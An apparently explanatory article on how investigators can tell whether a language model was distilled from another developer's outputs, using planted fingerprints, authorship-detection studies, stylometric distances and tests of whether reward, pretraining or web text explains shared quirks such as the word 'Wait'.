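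The difficulty is that a stronger push towards green tokens makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by concentrating the push where a student is most likely to learn from it. They use a stand-in for the unknown student and change each token's score in proportion to

q × (1 − L) for a green token, and q × (0 − L) for any other

where q is the stand-in's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.6, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.16, but one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.004. The teacher therefore rarely has to write an odd word just because it is green. On school mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, this lowered p from 0.09 to 0.01.

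A planted fingerprint is much better evidence than a natural one that a student was trained on the teacher's text. The key is random and secret, so neither similar rewards nor similar books and web pages could give another model the same preference. But the fingerprint can't show that the student's developer collected the text deliberately, since the teacher's writing on the web would carry it too. It also doesn't show that a particular quirk came from the teacher.

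A fingerprint can itself be a quirk. In *Asking Back*, for example, researchers planted a conversational habit as a watermark. If two developers' models share an odd habit, one developer might have planted it to detect copying.

Planted fingerprints may not survive further training as well as syntactic marks do. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* cites work in which later training weakened or removed such fingerprints. Jang and colleagues leave to future research whether they persist through preference training and reinforcement learning, as syntactic marks do.

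## What text comparison shows about models released in 2026

Researchers have tested SCOUT and similar methods mostly on small open models with known teachers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) has the broadest comparison of the large commercial models of 2026. The researchers gave leading AI models a single text and asked which model had written it. Three of the models they asked attributed nearly everything by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This appears to support Anthropic's accusation that both companies distilled Claude. The result is decent evidence about where the two models' prose style came from, but much weaker evidence about where their reasoning habits came from.

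### Thirty-four writers and five detectors

The texts came from 34 models that 11 developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote about 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds from the same prompts. Each news prompt gave only the topic and length of one of 25 real articles from October 2026. After a few refusals, 2,542 texts remained. The median news article had 874 words and the median story about 2,000.

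Five models then served as detectors. Each read one text at a time, with no web access, sample texts or list of candidates. It had to name the developer, model family and exact version, and list the features of the text that pointed to them. The table shows how often each detector named the right developer.

| Detector | Texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts by the other eight developers |
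|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed 93% and 99% of all texts to OpenAI or Anthropic, so their answers are nearly useless. The other three detectors could clearly tell the big developers apart but made mistakes about the smaller ones. All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 and M3.1 Flash to OpenAI's GPT models.

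All three detectors attributed more texts to Anthropic than the 299 that Claude models had written. Google's Argon attributed 816, more than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (689) or Fable 5.2 (587), so a bias towards their own developer doesn't explain the results.

The detectors were very poor at naming exact versions. Fable 5.2 named the right version for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the detectors usually named an older model by the same developer. Their answers therefore can't show whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5, as the American agencies write, or mostly from Claude Opus models, as Anthropic's account suggests.

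### Changes between one release and the next

A resemblance to Claude is stronger evidence of distillation if it appears suddenly. If Moonshot's models had always read like Claude, the likeness might have an ordinary early cause, such as similar instructions to the people who wrote the first training examples. The table shows how often the three better detectors identified the right developer for successive models in five families.

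| Model | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (updated version) | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
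| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 67% | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fable 5.2 recognised 58 of Kimi K2.6's 75 texts as Moonshot's and none of Kimi K3's, which suggests that K3 no longer writes like its predecessors. Alibaba's models show the same pattern, except that the newest ones read like GPT. Fable 5.2 recognised so few texts from Zhipu's and MiniMax's earlier models that a fall to zero is little evidence of a change in style.

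The other two detectors' results for Kimi are less clear. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts from Kimi K2, which came out nearly a year before K3, to Claude, and Argon attributed 93%. Taken alone, the two detectors' results for K2 and K3 would suggest that Kimi had always read like Claude. But Opus 5.5 correctly attributed half of the K2.5 texts to Moonshot, so its results show neither a constant resemblance to Claude nor a steady drift towards it.

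Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, and it mostly failed to recognise the models in the table released after that. It may never have read anything by Kimi K3. The exceptions were GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in September and October and whose texts it always attributed correctly. Those models presumably still write enough like their predecessors to be recognisable. Kimi K3 apparently doesn't, but that could be because Moonshot developed a new style of its own. The case for inheritance depends on whether K3's writing is actually close to Claude's.

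Web text is a poor explanation for these shifts. Developers all collect much the same web text, which now includes a great deal of model-written prose, so it should shift their new models in roughly the same direction. But the detectors classified Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as Claude and Qwen3.8 Max as GPT, although all three came out within two months. Something specific to each developer seems to be involved, and the obvious candidate is the choice of teacher model.

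The detectors attributed most texts by MiniMax's M2.5 to Claude, but nearly every text by M3 and M3.1 Flash to GPT. MiniMax released M2.5 in the same month that Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude. A later switch to training on GPT text would explain the change, and it would fit the finding by Jang and colleagues that training on a second teacher's text quickly hides the traces of the first. If MiniMax did switch, M3 could still have habits from Claude that no longer show in its prose.

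The match between these verdicts and the public accusations is less impressive than it looks. The American agencies accuse Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling both Claude models and GPT-5, so a verdict of either "Claude" or "GPT" would have matched. Kimi K3 is a better test because the agencies link that release specifically to Claude.

The results for Qwen3.6 suggest that the method can also miss distillation. Anthropic lists it among the models that Alibaba trained on Claude's traces, yet Fable 5.2 recognised 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted came too late to be used in training that model, so Alibaba may have trained it on little of Claude's text. Alibaba may also have used traces on technical subjects, which could change how Qwen solves problems without changing how it writes short stories.

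Similar claims predate the 2026 models. In 2025, outside analysts compared the wording of DeepSeek's updated R1, R1-0528, with that of other models and saw a shift towards Google's Gemini. The release dates are consistent with DeepSeek having trained on Gemini's text. As with Kimi K3, a change between two versions of the same model was stronger evidence than a resemblance in one version would have been. But similar wording alone couldn't show whether DeepSeek had trained on Gemini's text or, if it had, how it obtained that text.

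### Do detectors just fall back on a famous name?

A detector that doesn't recognise a text sometimes answers "Claude" because it has to answer something and Claude is well known. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, but 79% when it named one of the eight smaller developers. An answer of "Moonshot" is therefore much better evidence than an answer of "Claude".

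Desai and colleagues accept that most of the open-model texts attributed to Claude are cases of this sort, because the detectors cited few features distinctive of Claude. They give two arguments that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions.

The first uses the reasons the detectors gave. The researchers split these reasons into observations and had Opus 5.5 group those that described the same feature, such as dry wit. Opus 5.5 then labelled each observation without being told which detector had made it or which developer it pointed to. A feature counted as a Claude trait if it came up at least twice as often in observations pointing to Claude as in those pointing to other developers.

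A model counted as sharing a trait if the share of its texts with that trait was at or above the midpoint between Claude's share and that of the next-highest big developer. Suppose the detectors flagged dry wit in 40% of Claude's texts, 10% of GPT's and 6% of Gemini's. The midpoint between 40% and 10% is 25%, so a model with dry wit in 30% of its texts would count as sharing the trait.

All three detectors found Claude's dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also found endings that return to the opening and articles that end with a quotation, and Argon found dashes with spaces around them and asides in parentheses. The detectors found all of these traits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. In texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two newest MiniMax models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits and almost none of Claude's.

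Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most of the Kimi K2 texts to Claude, but they cited far fewer of Claude's traits than they did for K3. So attributing a text to Claude does not by itself lead a detector to cite Claude's traits, which a sceptic could otherwise offer as an explanation for the K3 results.

The second argument doesn't depend on a language model's opinion at all. The researchers measured the frequency of the 150 most common words, along with 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, such as em dashes and the number of words per sentence. They put all of these on a common scale by converting them to z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. They then used Burrows' Delta, a long-established measure in the study of disputed authorship:

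distance between models A and B = average over all features of |A's mean z-score − B's mean z-score|

With just three features, if A's mean scores were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and B's were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, the differences would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the distance would be 0.2. The researchers estimate about the same distance between a model and itself, by splitting each model's texts into two random halves.

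The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, apart from Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 away from the nearest model from the big three developers. The same companies' earlier models were at least 0.27 away. By this measure, Kimi K3 is almost as close to a Claude model as a model is to itself. The closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match between the two orderings).

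This is the best evidence in the study, because a model's fame doesn't affect counts of words like "the" and "but". It also makes it unlikely that K3 just has a new style that the detectors weren't trained on.

Recent models from several developers share a dense style, which could make them look alike without any copying. The researchers therefore measured density in six ways, including the number of nouns stacked together and how predictable each word was, and removed whatever these measures could explain. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in stories, news and op-eds. However, K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%, and only 7 of the 12 retested shifts towards Claude remained statistically significant. The shifts towards GPT hardly changed, and 16 of 18 remained significant.

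About half of K3's move towards Claude therefore coincided with denser writing. K3 could also have learned that density from Claude, so correcting for it may understate the effect of Claude's text.

Even if the resemblance is real, it doesn't show how a model acquired Claude's style. The published distances are only to Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so they can't show whether one Chinese model got the style from another. Moonshot released K3 a month before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which left Zhipu little time to train on K3's outputs, but possibly enough. A model could also have picked up the style from training that used Claude's grades as rewards, a method Anthropic says DeepSeek used.

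### Finished answers and hidden reasoning

The study used only finished answers, not the traces that the models wrote beforehand, so it can't show whether Kimi K3 reasons like Claude. A model's answers can differ sharply from its traces, as R1's do, and a developer can easily use different sources for each. It might train a model on one company's polished answers but develop the model's reasoning habits using an open model or its own reinforcement learning.

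The alleged training data only loosely fits the resemblance. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and Zhipu mostly concern traces, coding, tool use and relayed customer requests, which wouldn't obviously teach a model to end a news article on a quotation or to write with dry wit. Some of the relayed requests may well have been for ordinary prose, or the companies may have collected other text that Anthropic doesn't describe. Nobody has shown which examples changed K3's style.

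If Claude and Kimi K3 end articles in the same peculiar way, the study makes inheritance the leading explanation, but it does little to explain a shared phrase at the start of their reasoning traces.

Comparing Kimi K3 with the earlier K2.5 may be more useful here than comparing it with Claude. Both Kimi models' weights are published, so an investigator can give them the same questions and measure how often the quirk appears in their reasoning traces. If the rate is the same, whatever made K3's prose more like Claude's isn't needed to explain the quirk. If the quirk first appears in K3, the case that it came from Claude is stronger, although Moonshot will have changed many other things between the two releases.

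There is little direct evidence about the reasoning traces. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were unusually compatible with a closed model's hidden reasoning, but this cannot establish distillation.

Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect called concerns about distillation largely overblown because distillation takes up only a small part of the training process, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. He may be right about how much of K3's ability came from elsewhere. His argument is weaker for style, because a short round of fine-tuning can change a model's style a lot.

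### Models that name the wrong developer

Models sometimes state that another company made them. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer. A wrong name does not prove distillation, because a language model has no record of its own training. It continues the conversation with a likely answer, and the name in that answer can come from several sources.

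A model can also pick up another model's name from web text. People post millions of chatbot conversations, and in many of them the chatbot answers "Who are you?" with "I'm ChatGPT" or "I'm Claude". Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the tokens in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A base model trained on such pages may learn that an AI assistant usually gives one of a few famous names. If its developer doesn't train it to give the right name, it may give a famous one even if the developer never deliberately trained it on that company's model's outputs.

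Prompts can also lead a model to give another model's name. Companies usually put hidden instructions before the user's first message, and these often specify what the model should call itself. A question that mentions Claude also makes "Claude" a more likely answer. And if a service relays the request to another company's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, the name that seems wrong is the correct name of the model that answered.

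A model can also name the wrong developer because it shares weights with another developer's model. MarketWatch reports that Cursor's coding model Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If such a model named Moonshot as its maker, that would reflect the weights it was built on, not distillation. Six of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues examined were community fine-tunes of existing models, so for those models a name counted as wrong might be partly correct.

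Models do not seem to have any special ability to recognise their own writing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed none of the 150 texts by DeepSeek's models to DeepSeek, although it had written half of them.

An identity claim would be stronger evidence if the investigator ran the published weights without hidden instructions, asked neutral questions many times and in several languages, and reported how often each name came up. A model that calls itself Claude in 60% of 500 conversations is a much better lead than a screenshot of one conversation. Testing the base model and the previous release also helps, since either may already give the name just as often.

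When a model identifies itself as another developer's model, specific details are better evidence of distillation than a famous name. If a model describes itself in an unusual sentence that Claude also uses and that hardly appears on the web, chance and web text are poor explanations for the match. A claim to be one particular version is also informative if that version came out only weeks before the model making the claim, because few web pages about it would have accumulated by then.

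If a model never calls itself by another model's name, that is almost no evidence that it wasn't trained on the other model's output. A developer can search its training data for "Claude" and "Anthropic" and delete or replace every match in an afternoon, and it has a commercial reason to do so even if it was allowed to use the text. Removing the teacher model's rhythm, punctuation and way of ending paragraphs is much harder, so a wrong name is best used as a reason to compare the two models' writing.

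## Testing whether reward, pretraining or web text explains the quirk

A model trained on a teacher's text may have picked up a particular quirk elsewhere. Its own reinforcement learning may have produced the quirk, or its base model may already have had it, either from human writing or from web pages that other models wrote. Each explanation predicts how often the quirk should appear in models that never trained on the teacher's traces. Investigators can test these predictions by finding such models or, with enough computing power, training them.

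### Reward without a teacher

The best evidence that reward can produce self-interruptions comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no example traces to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* reports counts of ten words that three experts associated with reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "wait". The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. In one trace, the model interrupted a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

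The figures are counts, not rates, so longer responses raise them. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and responses suddenly grew longer. That probably explains part of the late spike, but extra length alone wouldn't make a nearly absent word common.

*SRPO* (2025) describes another run in which signs of reflection became more frequent during reinforcement learning. Responses were counted if they contained any phrase from a list that included "but" and "maybe". Almost any long response contains "but", so this is weaker evidence than R1-Zero.

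If reward alone creates the habit, other reward-only models (base models trained by reinforcement learning with no example traces) should show it too, whatever base they start from. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) and the General-Reasoner project each applied one training recipe to several open base models. Kou and colleagues measured the resulting models and also ran their own recipe. The table shows how many times the models wrote "wait" per thousand tokens.

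| Recipe | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | Under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner | Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.04 |
| General-Reasoner | Qwen3-4B | Under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Kou and colleagues' own | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Under 0.01 | 0 |
| Kou and colleagues' own | Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
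| Kou and colleagues' own | OLMo-3 7B | About 5 | 4 to 5 |

The base model matters more than the reinforcement learning recipe. With one exception, the only model that wrote "wait" often after reinforcement learning was OLMo-3, which already did so before. The exception is General-Reasoner's version of Qwen3-4B, which wrote sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A different recipe on the same base model left the word almost absent, so reward can bring out a faint tendency but doesn't do so reliably.

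A model can also learn to correct itself without using the word "Wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate R1's training in which the model developed complex self-correction but never adopted R1-Zero's human-sounding tone. Reward is therefore a reasonable explanation for why two models both correct their mistakes, but a poor explanation for why both say "Wait" when they do.

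Reward has a much larger effect on habits that a model already has. Besides the rise in OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the frequency of "wait" from 4.95 to 6.62 per thousand tokens in MiMo-7B, Xiaomi's open model. In OLMo-3, the word also became a better sign of an error in the preceding reasoning. The researchers gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after faulty openings and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct ones.

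But the direction of the effect depends on the recipe. After 400 steps, OLMo-3's own recipe raised the rate of "wait" to 1.58 times its starting level, while one version of Kou and colleagues' recipe, which left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, lowered it to 0.81 times its starting level. Two developers who both reward correct answers could therefore push the same habit in opposite directions.

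Reward can erase a habit that a model has copied. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" didn't appear once in about 3 million tokens. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so the researchers repeated the test with a higher limit, and the word still almost disappeared. A reasoning model that never writes "wait" may therefore have learned from a teacher that wrote it often.

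### Nine hundred traces against reinforcement learning alone

Another way to test reward is to compare its effects on a base model with those of a teacher's traces on the same model. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer each of the 920 AIME competition problems from 1983 to 2023 once. They then fine-tuned the base model five times over on all the responses, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers, and compared this student with three reward-only models that other teams had built from the same base.

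| Model | Training material | AIME 2024 score | Average response on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | None | 16.8% | 1,148 tokens |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 problems | 27.3% | 1,182 tokens |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 problems | 41.9% | 10,174 tokens |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 problems | 50.6% | 7,916 tokens |
| Student of R1 | 920 traces | 61.2% | 13,975 tokens |

Hu and colleagues compared the language of the models by counting the words in their answers to the 2024 problems that appeared on three lists. The first list had human-sounding words such as "okay", "hmm", "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", the second had connecting words such as "but", "however" and "alternatively", and the third had mathematical words such as "denote" and "simplify".

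The student used human-sounding and connecting words far more often than DAPO-32B did. "Wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in its responses and almost absent from DAPO-32B's. The two models used about the same number of mathematical words. The other reward-only models and the base model showed a similar pattern to DAPO-32B, whereas the student's word use closely resembled R1's.

The student's longer responses inflate its counts but can't explain a difference this large. Open-Reasoner-Zero almost never wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' tests, even though its responses were nearly three-quarters as long as the student's.

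Hu and colleagues then blocked the student from writing 16 of these words, including "wait", "but" and "perhaps". Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with DAPO-32B, while its score on the easier MATH500 problems fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. In one response, the student switched to Chinese and wrote the equivalent of "but wait a moment", which the block didn't cover. So it had learned to stop and reconsider, as well as to use R1's English words when doing so.

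The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of traces, because other teams trained the reward-only models, each with its own problems, prompts and settings. Hu and colleagues also report that the student changed approach and questioned its own work more often than the others. Unlike the word counts, this result relies on GPT-4o to recognise the behaviour, and Kou and colleagues found that such judgements can be badly wrong. In a sample of OLMo-3's sentences, one model's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, while human experts' labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

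The 2025 version, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, presented the results as a comparison in which distillation did better than reinforcement learning. The 2026 version mostly tries to explain why so few examples are enough. The second framing is safer, since R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, often writes "wait". Hu and colleagues suggest that the larger base model already had the habit to some degree, or that DeepSeek ran its training better.

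For a model built on Qwen2.5-32B, though, frequent use of "wait" is good evidence that its training data included traces. Alibaba's QwQ-32B has this base and writes the word 4.4 times per thousand tokens. Alibaba describes QwQ-32B mainly as a product of reinforcement learning, but says training began from a "cold-start checkpoint", a model already fine-tuned on some examples. Those examples, which Alibaba hasn't published, are the most likely source of QwQ-32B's "wait", although they may have come from an earlier Alibaba model rather than another company's.

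### Quirks with a known reward behind them

ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" is the best-documented case of a reward producing an odd verbal habit. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread more evenly.

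OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy reward by comparing how its rewards scored answers with and without the creature words. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained mentions of goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

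Copying helped the habit of mentioning goblins spread even within OpenAI. A reward created the habit, and later models could then pick it up from text that earlier models had written. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If another company fine-tuned a model on GPT-5.5's answers, that model could pick up the habit without the company making OpenAI's mistake of rewarding it. If the model also favoured raccoons, ogres and pigeons, copying would be a much more likely explanation than a second reward that happened to favour the same creatures.

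An outsider can check whether a quirk clusters in one setting, but comparing rewards requires the developer's records. Sometimes the training problems are public, and they can be as informative as the reward. DAPO-32B, for example, learned from problems whose answers were all whole numbers. When Hu and colleagues tested it, it worked out 3/56 on one problem but gave 3 as its final answer. On a multiple-choice question, it correctly picked C, then added "Answer: 3". Two developers who trained models on the same problems with the same reward might both get this habit without either copying the other, so even a habit that looks arbitrary can be a product of convergence.

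### Habits of the base model

Similar pretraining is a good explanation for why reasoning models share the habits of rechecking and backtracking, because base models do both. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining and isn't unique to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* similarly finds that models still in pretraining can correct faulty reasoning when prompted with "Wait,".

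Base models vary in how much they show these habits. To help explain why Qwen models often reason well, Hu and colleagues cite work by Kanishk Gandhi and others on four useful habits, including verification and backtracking. In that work, a Llama model that mostly lacked the habits gained much less than a Qwen model from the same reinforcement learning. Two reasoning models built on Qwen could therefore both recheck their work because Qwen does, even if their developers used different rewards.

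Pretraining can also explain habits that look like malfunctions. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in a single trace, which DeepSeek attributes to a base model trained mostly on those two languages. In a separate test on its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, DeepSeek found that language mixing got steadily worse under reinforcement learning unless an extra reward discouraged it. The pretraining data determined which languages the model could mix, and rewarding correct answers made the mixing more frequent. Another company's bilingual model could easily develop the same habit.

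If a quirk comes from the pretrained prior, both developers' base models should show it before any later training, and so should other base models that read similar text. The test is to give the base models a few hundred problems and count. A count of zero still leaves some uncertainty, but it is easy to calculate:

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / number of tokens read

Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens that the Qwen2.5-32B base model generated with one of their prompts. The base model's true rate of "wait" under those conditions is therefore very unlikely to exceed about 0.007 per thousand tokens, compared with 3.25 for the student model that DeepSeek trained from the same base.

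The investigator should try several prompts, because a base model's output can depend heavily on the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 when they gave it only the question, but 4.7% and 5.8% when they added either of two standard sets of instructions. A prompt that changes accuracy this much could easily keep the quirk from appearing too.

When a base model has the quirk, its pretraining data may have included another model's traces. The table shows how many times several base models wrote "wait" per thousand tokens in tests by Kou and colleagues.

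| Base model | "Wait" | Traces or other reasoning data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Under 0.01 | Not known |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | Unclear |
| OLMo-3 7B after main pretraining | 0.04 | Not yet added |
| OLMo-3 7B, finished base | 4.94 | Yes |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 | Yes |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | 0.93 to 1.96 | Not known |

The three models with rates above 4 all come from developers that deliberately included reasoning data. Even OLMo-3's rate of 0.04 after main pretraining overstates the habit, because a panel of human experts judged only 2 of 27 uses of the word from that stage to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from the stage after the developers added the reasoning traces. So for recent models, finding a habit in the finished base model is weak evidence that it came from human writing.

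DeepSeek-V3-Base is a more convincing case of a habit that came from ordinary training text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the line "Wait, I'm overthinking" in one of the model's answers. DeepSeek says the model's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI first released o1 to the public, so V3-Base can't have learned the phrase from web pages that quoted o1. DeepSeek also wrote that the mathematics and code in the training data included a large volume of "reasoning trace data", but didn't say who or what had written it. Likely sources include people working through problems on forums and older chatbots. If DeepSeek's date is right, R1-Zero's "wait" most likely began as a human habit that reward then made more common.

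### Text from the web

In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a user's request, saying it violated OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally picked some of it up while training Grok on web data. DeepSeek has since given a similar explanation of how OpenAI's answers got into its own training data.

The web-text explanation is more plausible than it may sound, because a base model learns what usually follows each kind of text. Suppose ChatGPT conversations appear on one web page in a thousand, but on nine in ten of the pages where an AI assistant refuses a request. A model trained on this web text would rarely mention OpenAI, but once it began a refusal, it would be likely to cite OpenAI's policy.

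Grok may have picked up the line from web text or from OpenAI's models, which Musk later told a court xAI had partly distilled. Anyone can test the web text explanation, because xAI published the weights of Grok-1's base model in 2024. An investigator could have the base model complete a few hundred refusals and count how many name OpenAI. If many do, web text is a sufficient explanation, but if hardly any do, the line more likely came from the examples xAI used in later training.

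Web text mostly contains model output that people can see and paste. It is therefore a good explanation for a refusal, a favourite metaphor or an overused dash, but a poor one for a phrase that appears only in a closed model's hidden traces. R1's traces, however, have been public since January 2025, so newer base models can learn R1's reasoning habits from ordinary web pages.

If a quirk spread through the web, it should be more common in base models whose training data ends after the teacher's release than in earlier ones. It should also appear in new base models from many developers, including any that avoid distillation, as ByteDance reportedly now does. The most useful test would compare three base models from one developer, two whose data ends before the teacher's release and one whose data ends after it. If the quirk was already becoming more common between the two earlier models, the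 teacher can't have started the trend.

Alibaba's base models come close to this. Qwen2.5, released before R1, and Qwen3, released a few months after it, almost never wrote "wait". Qwen3.5, released in 2026, writes it about once or twice per thousand tokens. The timing fits the spread of R1's traces across the web, but it fits equally well if Alibaba deliberately added reasoning traces to Qwen3.5's training data.

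OLMo-3 helps separate these two explanations, because "wait" became about a hundred times as frequent in the only training stage to which its developers had added reasoning traces. The web pages it was trained on may have been too old to contain many traces, though, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect of web text on models from 2026.

### What each origin predicts

Each possible origin of a shared quirk makes different predictions about where it first appears and which other models have it.

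| Origin | Where the quirk first appears | Other models that should have it | Evidence against this origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rewards | During reinforcement learning | Reward-only models from several different bases | Reward-only models improve without it |
| Pretrained prior | Early in pretraining | Most base models that read similar text, including old ones | The base model lacks it under several prompts |
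| Web text | Base models with data from after the teacher's release | New base models from many developers | Older base models have it just as often |
| Teacher's traces | The first stage that includes the traces | Other students of the same teacher | The model had it just as often before that stage |
| Same base model's weights | The common base model | Other models built on that base | The two models have different bases |

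The exact form of a quirk can also help identify its source, because students tend to copy details that affect nothing. In Kou and colleagues' tests, both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student wrote the word as "Wait," with a capital and a comma almost nine times in ten. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also wrote "wait", but used this form at most one time in ten, a difference that counting the word alone would miss.

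The form of the word is less reliable evidence of copying after a lot of reinforcement learning. During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the share of uses written as "Wait," with the capital and comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as the model began to write phrases like "Wait no" and "Wait let me". A mismatch in form is therefore weaker evidence against copying than a match is evidence for it. Sometimes a student model doesn't even pick up the word. NVIDIA fine-tuned OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B on responses from R1-0528, but the model rarely writes "wait" and very often opens sentences with "but" or "perhaps". R1 is still the likely source of its hesitant style.

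### One base model, one reward and two teachers

None of these comparisons is fully controlled, because the models differ in several ways at once. A decisive experiment would train identical copies of one base model with the same reward and vary only the traces they were trained on first.

1. The researchers choose a base model that has read no model-written traces but can already solve some of the problems, since reward has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.
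2. They collect correct traces on the same problems from two teachers, one that has the quirk and one that doesn't.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on each teacher's traces and leave a third copy alone.
4. They measure the quirk in all three copies.
5. They put all three through the same reinforcement learning, several times with different random seeds, and save checkpoints along the way.
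6. They measure the quirk again with the same prompts and sampling settings.

The table shows invented rates per thousand tokens for two possible outcomes.

| Traces before reinforcement learning | Rate before | Rate after, if reward produces the quirk | Rate after, if the quirk is inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacher with the quirk | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Teacher without the quirk | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

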